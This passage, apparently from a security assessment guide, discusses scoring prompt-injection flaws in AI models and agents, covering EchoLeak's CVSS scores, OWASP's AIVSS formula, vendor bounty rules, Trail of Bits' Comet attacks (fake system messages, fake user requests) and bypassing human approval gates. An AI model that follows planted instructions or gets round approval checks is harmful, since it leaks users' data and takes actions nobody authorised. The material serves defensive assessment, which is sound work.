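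The test also shows little about auto mode. If the 0.09% refers to the same three models, only about two of 2,160 attacks succeeded without any permission checks, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. The low success rate is mostly due to the models. In Codex, by contrast, the reviewer cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

The comparison with OpenAI also has limits. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products and didn't test the safeguards in either company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. Willison quotes a tweet from Anthropic's side suggesting that the article should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". The test is good evidence for a much smaller claim, that Anthropic's recent models resist attacks prepared for an older one.

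### Two scores for EchoLeak

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score combines an exploitability score and an impact score. Exploitability depends on whether the attacker can work over a network, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs a login and whether another person has to take part. Impact depends on the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score also takes into account scope, which is whether the damage spreads beyond the authority of the component that contains the flaw.

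GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two scores for EchoLeak, the attack that stole data from Microsoft 365 Copilot through an email. One is from Microsoft, and the other is from NIST's US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

| | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
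| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Impact | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| **Base score** | **9.3 (critical)** | **7.5 (high)** |
| Base score if the attack had needed a click | 8.2 (high) | 6.5 (medium) |

The last row is a calculation for a hypothetical version of the attack. When scope is unchanged, CVSS adds exploitability to impact. When scope has changed, it multiplies the sum by 1.08, up to a maximum of 10:

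$$3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5 \qquad\qquad 1.08 \times (3.9 + 4.7) \approx 9.3$$

More of the difference comes from scope than from integrity. Changing only the scope in NVD's assessment would raise its score from 7.5 to 8.6, and also adding a small loss of integrity would raise it to 9.3.

The dispute over scope is about where to draw a trust boundary. The attack stayed inside one system if Copilot and the employee's files are treated as a single system, but it crossed into another if Copilot is a separate system that only has permission to read the files. The record doesn't include either organisation's reasoning, but the second view fits the attack better, because the flaw was in how Copilot handled text and the documents lost were stored elsewhere. CVSS 4.0 replaces the scope metric with separate impact ratings for the vulnerable system and for any others the attack reaches, so reviewers have to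 say which system suffers each loss.

More than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, the record also contained an estimate that it had about a 7% chance of exploitation activity within 30 days. Automated numbers like this can mislead people who use them to set priorities without checking what they measure. For a company using Copilot, it would have been more urgent to find out which files an attacker could have reached.

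### Whether a required click should lower the score

In CVSS 3.1, an attack that needs another person's participation gets an exploitability score about 27% lower than one that doesn't. Similarly, in Microsoft's general severity ratings, a critical flaw in a server product may drop to "important" if the attack requires user interaction. This is sensible because many people will never open the malicious page, and some who see it will become suspicious.

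The reduction for user interaction is the same however many people click, though. Asking an assistant to summarise a web page counts as an interaction, but it is also what the assistant is for. Every Trail of Bits attack on Comet relied on that request. An attack that needs only this request is much harder for users to avoid than one that needs them to click past a warning, because they see no warning when they make the request.

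It isn't always clear what counts as user interaction. EchoLeak needed an employee to ask Copilot a question after the email arrived, yet Microsoft and NVD both recorded that it needed no user interaction. That was fair, since employees with Copilot routinely ask it questions. CVSS 4.0 reduces the problem by distinguishing passive interaction, such as ordinary use of the product, from active interaction, in which the user does something specific with the attacker's material.

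The need for a user to click "approve" is the most doubtful reason to lower a finding's score. If people approve most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, requiring approval hardly lowers the likelihood of harm. Reviewers who lower the score for this reason and then list human approval as a mitigation would also count the same weak control twice.

### AIVSS and the agent's powers

A CVSS score describes a flaw without saying much about how independently the surrounding agent can act. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to add this. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. OWASP starts from a CVSS 4.0 base score, so reviewers can't enter either of EchoLeak's scores, which use version 3.1. They then rate ten characteristics of the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1:

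- autonomy
- tools
- control through natural language
- use of context
- unpredictability
- opacity
- memory
- changes of identity
- work with other agents
- ability to modify itself

If $B$ is the CVSS base score, $F$ is the sum of the ten ratings, $T$ is a multiplier for how developed the attack is and $M$ is a factor for mitigations, then:

$$\text{AIVSS} = \left(B + (10 - B)\cdot\frac{F}{10}\cdot T\right)\cdot M$$

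$T$ is 1 for a flaw that attackers already use, 0.97 for one with a working demonstration and 0.5 for one that is only theoretical. $M$ is 1 with weak or no mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

Suppose the reviewers give the forged invoice a CVSS base score of 6.5. They rate the assistant 1 for autonomy, tools, language, unpredictability and memory, 0.5 for context and opacity, and 0 for the rest, so $F$ is 6. With a working demonstration and no mitigations:

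$$6.5 + 3.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.97 \approx 8.5$$

That is a high severity. If the company then requires a person to approve every payment, the autonomy rating falls from 1 to 0, because the rubric gives 0 to an agent with a "human always in loop". $F$ becomes 5, and the score falls only to 8.2. But the approval step might also count as a partial mitigation, which would reduce the score to 6.8, a medium severity.

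The company could get this reduction without any evidence that people refuse bad payments, because OWASP's description of a partial mitigation includes controls that nobody has validated against realistic misuse. But OWASP also tells assessors to assume weak or no mitigation unless they can show that a control is effective and validated. Following that instruction is safer and would keep the score at 8.2 until reviewers had tested the approvals.

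The formula can also make nearly every flaw in a very powerful agent look equally urgent. In OWASP's first worked example, the agent's ratings add up to 9, and a flaw with a CVSS base score of only 2 would reach 9.0, which counts as critical. OWASP says a large increase in the score means that the agent's powers are the main risk, and that the company should restrict them instead of just patching the flaw. This is good advice, but it doesn't help a developer decide which of 20 critical findings to repair first.

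OWASP also warns against averaging AIVSS scores or comparing scores such as 9.4 and 9.7, because the steps between them don't represent equal amounts of harm. The formula itself has the same problem, since it adds ten rough ratings and treats a half-point for opacity as equal to a half-point for tools. The severity band is useful for a first sorting of findings, but the individual ratings are probably more useful because each identifies something the company could change.

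### Whether prompt injection alone is a vulnerability

Vendors' severity ratings and bounty rules, which set out the reports they will pay for, depend partly on whether they consider prompt injection a flaw before it causes any harm. One view is that the vulnerability is whatever lets an injected instruction reach something valuable, not the injection itself. Every current model can follow planted text, so a finding that a model followed an instruction in a document would, by itself, apply to almost every application.

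Microsoft (2023) introduced severity classes for AI flaws, including a category for attacks that manipulate a model's response to an individual request. When such an attack steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf, Microsoft rates it critical if it needs no user interaction and important if it needs one or more clicks. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats the flaw as a content-related issue. According to Cyber Security News, critical prompt injections that need no user interaction can earn Microsoft's highest bounties.

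Google also emphasises the result of an attack. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of qualifying attacks: an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door, and one that summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

OpenAI divides reports between a safety programme and a security programme. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* says that OpenAI's safety programme accepts reports of abuse and safety risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and that teams from both programmes review them. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* covers text that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it perform a harmful action or leak sensitive information. The behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time.

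A reproducibility threshold saves OpenAI's staff from investigating outputs that appeared once and never again. But it is a poor measure of danger, because an attack that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. It is also hard to tell whether an attack with a success rate near the threshold meets it. The second-best forged invoice worked in five of ten runs, which is consistent with a true success rate from 19% to 81%. A researcher should run the attack many more times before reporting it and include every failed run in the report.

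The rules work less well when a person acts on the output. Suppose a planted notice makes the assistant tell a clerk the wrong account number, and she types it into the bank's website herself. Under Microsoft's classes, this could be a content-related issue because the attacker has only influenced the output, but the company still loses the money. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* suggests keeping CVSS for the many AI findings that are ordinary security flaws, and rating the severity of harmful or misleading output by the customer's worst outcomes. The distinction is sound, although Intigriti runs bounty programmes and so has an interest in selling this kind of advice.

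To avoid the dispute in an internal review, the company should record an injection as a finding if reviewers can trace a path from the planted text to a harm, including a path that runs through an employee. An injection that only makes the assistant write a haiku can go in the report as an observation, because it shows testers where to look next.

A company that finds a prompt injection flaw in a vendor's product should report it privately and allow time for a fix before publishing. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. The report should describe the injection separately from the path by which data left, because the vendor may be able to close that path quickly even if it can't fix the injection.

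### What published assessments disclose

Security firms publish few detailed assessments of LLM products, and those serve partly as advertising. Trail of Bits gives the most technical detail in its account of Comet, which the firm audited in April 2025 and wrote about publicly ten months later. The testers developed five attacks from four techniques: false instructions for summarising a page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake requests from the user.

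NetSPI, another security firm, says it worked with Microsoft to build a standard method for testing more than 70 AI products. The method had to cover harmful and inappropriate output as well as technical flaws, because Microsoft had lacked a safe, repeatable way to test for both. NetSPI's account describes the partnership and the method, so a customer of one of those products would still need that product's test results.

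A developer's system card instead reports tests of a model, usually run by the developer itself. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives rates of harm across many simulated tasks. The table compares what that card and the Comet audit disclose.

| | Trail of Bits on Comet | OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The browser's AI features | The model in simulated office tasks |
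| Failed attacks | One: the fake warning with its spelling corrected | Rates of harm show how often the agent caused none, but these tasks tested mistakes more than attacks |
| Fixes | The client's word that it closed the gaps, but no retest | Results with and without the confirmation policy |
| Accepted risk | None named | Remaining rates, such as 4.3% for unauthorised transactions with the policy |

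The audit is better than the card at showing how someone could attack the finished product, but it omits the number of attempts, how often each attack worked and how severe the testers considered it. The card shows how often things went wrong, but a buyer can't use its figures for Astra to determine whether their own tools and permissions are safe.

A later report on Comet shows why the missing retest matters. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib of Brave, describes another prompt injection flaw in the browser. According to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity's AI-powered Comet browser leaves users vulnerable to phishing scams*, Brave reported the problem a month after Comet's launch. A command planted in a Reddit post could take over a user's Perplexity account when the user asked for a summary. Brave, which makes a rival browser and was building its own assistant, had a commercial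 reason to publicise the flaw, but the demonstration is specific enough for others to check.

Perplexity may well have blocked all the attacks that Trail of Bits found, but asking the assistant to summarize a page, the request that had exposed the user, was still dangerous afterwards. A buyer should therefore ask whether the vendor blocked the specific attacks reported or limited what any page could make the assistant do, and whether anyone tested the fix with new attacks.

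Anthropic's August article on auto mode is unusually open about the remaining gaps. It gives version numbers, names safeguards that Trajectory Labs didn't test and reports how many of Apollo's attacks auto mode still missed. It also recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, although testers in Anthropic's own experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. The advice might still be right for a rare change that an expert has time to study, but the experiment didn't test such a case. A company that follows the advice should therefore measure how well its own experts catch dangerous changes.

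A buyer can often get the full report by asking for it under a confidentiality agreement. The most useful pages are likely to be those listing the components the testers left out, the attacks that failed and the findings the vendor decided not to fix, which rarely appear in the public version.

### When human approval counts as a mitigation

Reviewers often lower a finding's severity because "a human approves the action". Before they do, they should give evidence on the four points below. The examples are about the accounts assistant's free-text emails, and the figures are again invented.

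| Question | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the software enforce the gate? | The developer's instructions tell the assistant to ask first | The mail server holds the message, and it stayed there when testers told the assistant to send it without asking |
| What does the person see? | A screenshot of the approval box | The full text, the recipient, the attachment, its sources and the clerk's original request, all from the software's own records |
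| How many requests arrive? | "Clerks approve sensitive emails" | 15 a week, with no more than six on the busiest day, and the names of those who answer them |
| How often do people refuse dangerous requests? | A 97% approval rate, or no known incidents | Clerks refused 17 of 20 fake dangerous requests and 4 of 200 harmless ones |

The first question can make the other three irrelevant. Trail of Bits reports bypassing human approval for system commands in three agent platforms and running its own code. Testers should therefore try to bypass the approval step before they measure how well people use it.

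The answers also depend on one another. A refusal rate measured with 15 requests a week doesn't apply if the company later sends the clerks 60 a week. A new screen or a new clerk can also change the rate. The report should state the conditions in which the rate was measured, just as it states the model version for an attack.

Twenty fake requests give only a rough estimate. Seventeen refusals are 85%, but the 95% interval runs from about 62% to 97%. If attackers can get a harmful email as far as the gate in 10% of attempts, the share that gets past the clerk is:

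$$0.10 \times (1 - 0.85) = 1.5\%$$

At the lower end of the interval, it would be 3.8%. With the 13.6% refusal rate from Anthropic's experiment, it would be 8.6%, barely better than having no approval. Cautious reviewers should use the lower end, particularly if approval is the last control before the harm.

This test assumes that clerks recognise real attacks as easily as fake ones. Testers may make the fakes too obvious because they know what they changed. The fakes should include difficult cases, such as an attachment with one rival price among 40 correct ones, and the report should give separate results for easy and hard requests. Frequent fakes may also keep clerks more alert, in which case the measured rate applies only while the company continues to send them.

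If the company can't run such a test before launch, the report can still describe the approval gate and recommend keeping it, but it should rate the finding as if the clerk approves everything. The company can lower the rating once it has measured how many dangerous requests she refuses.
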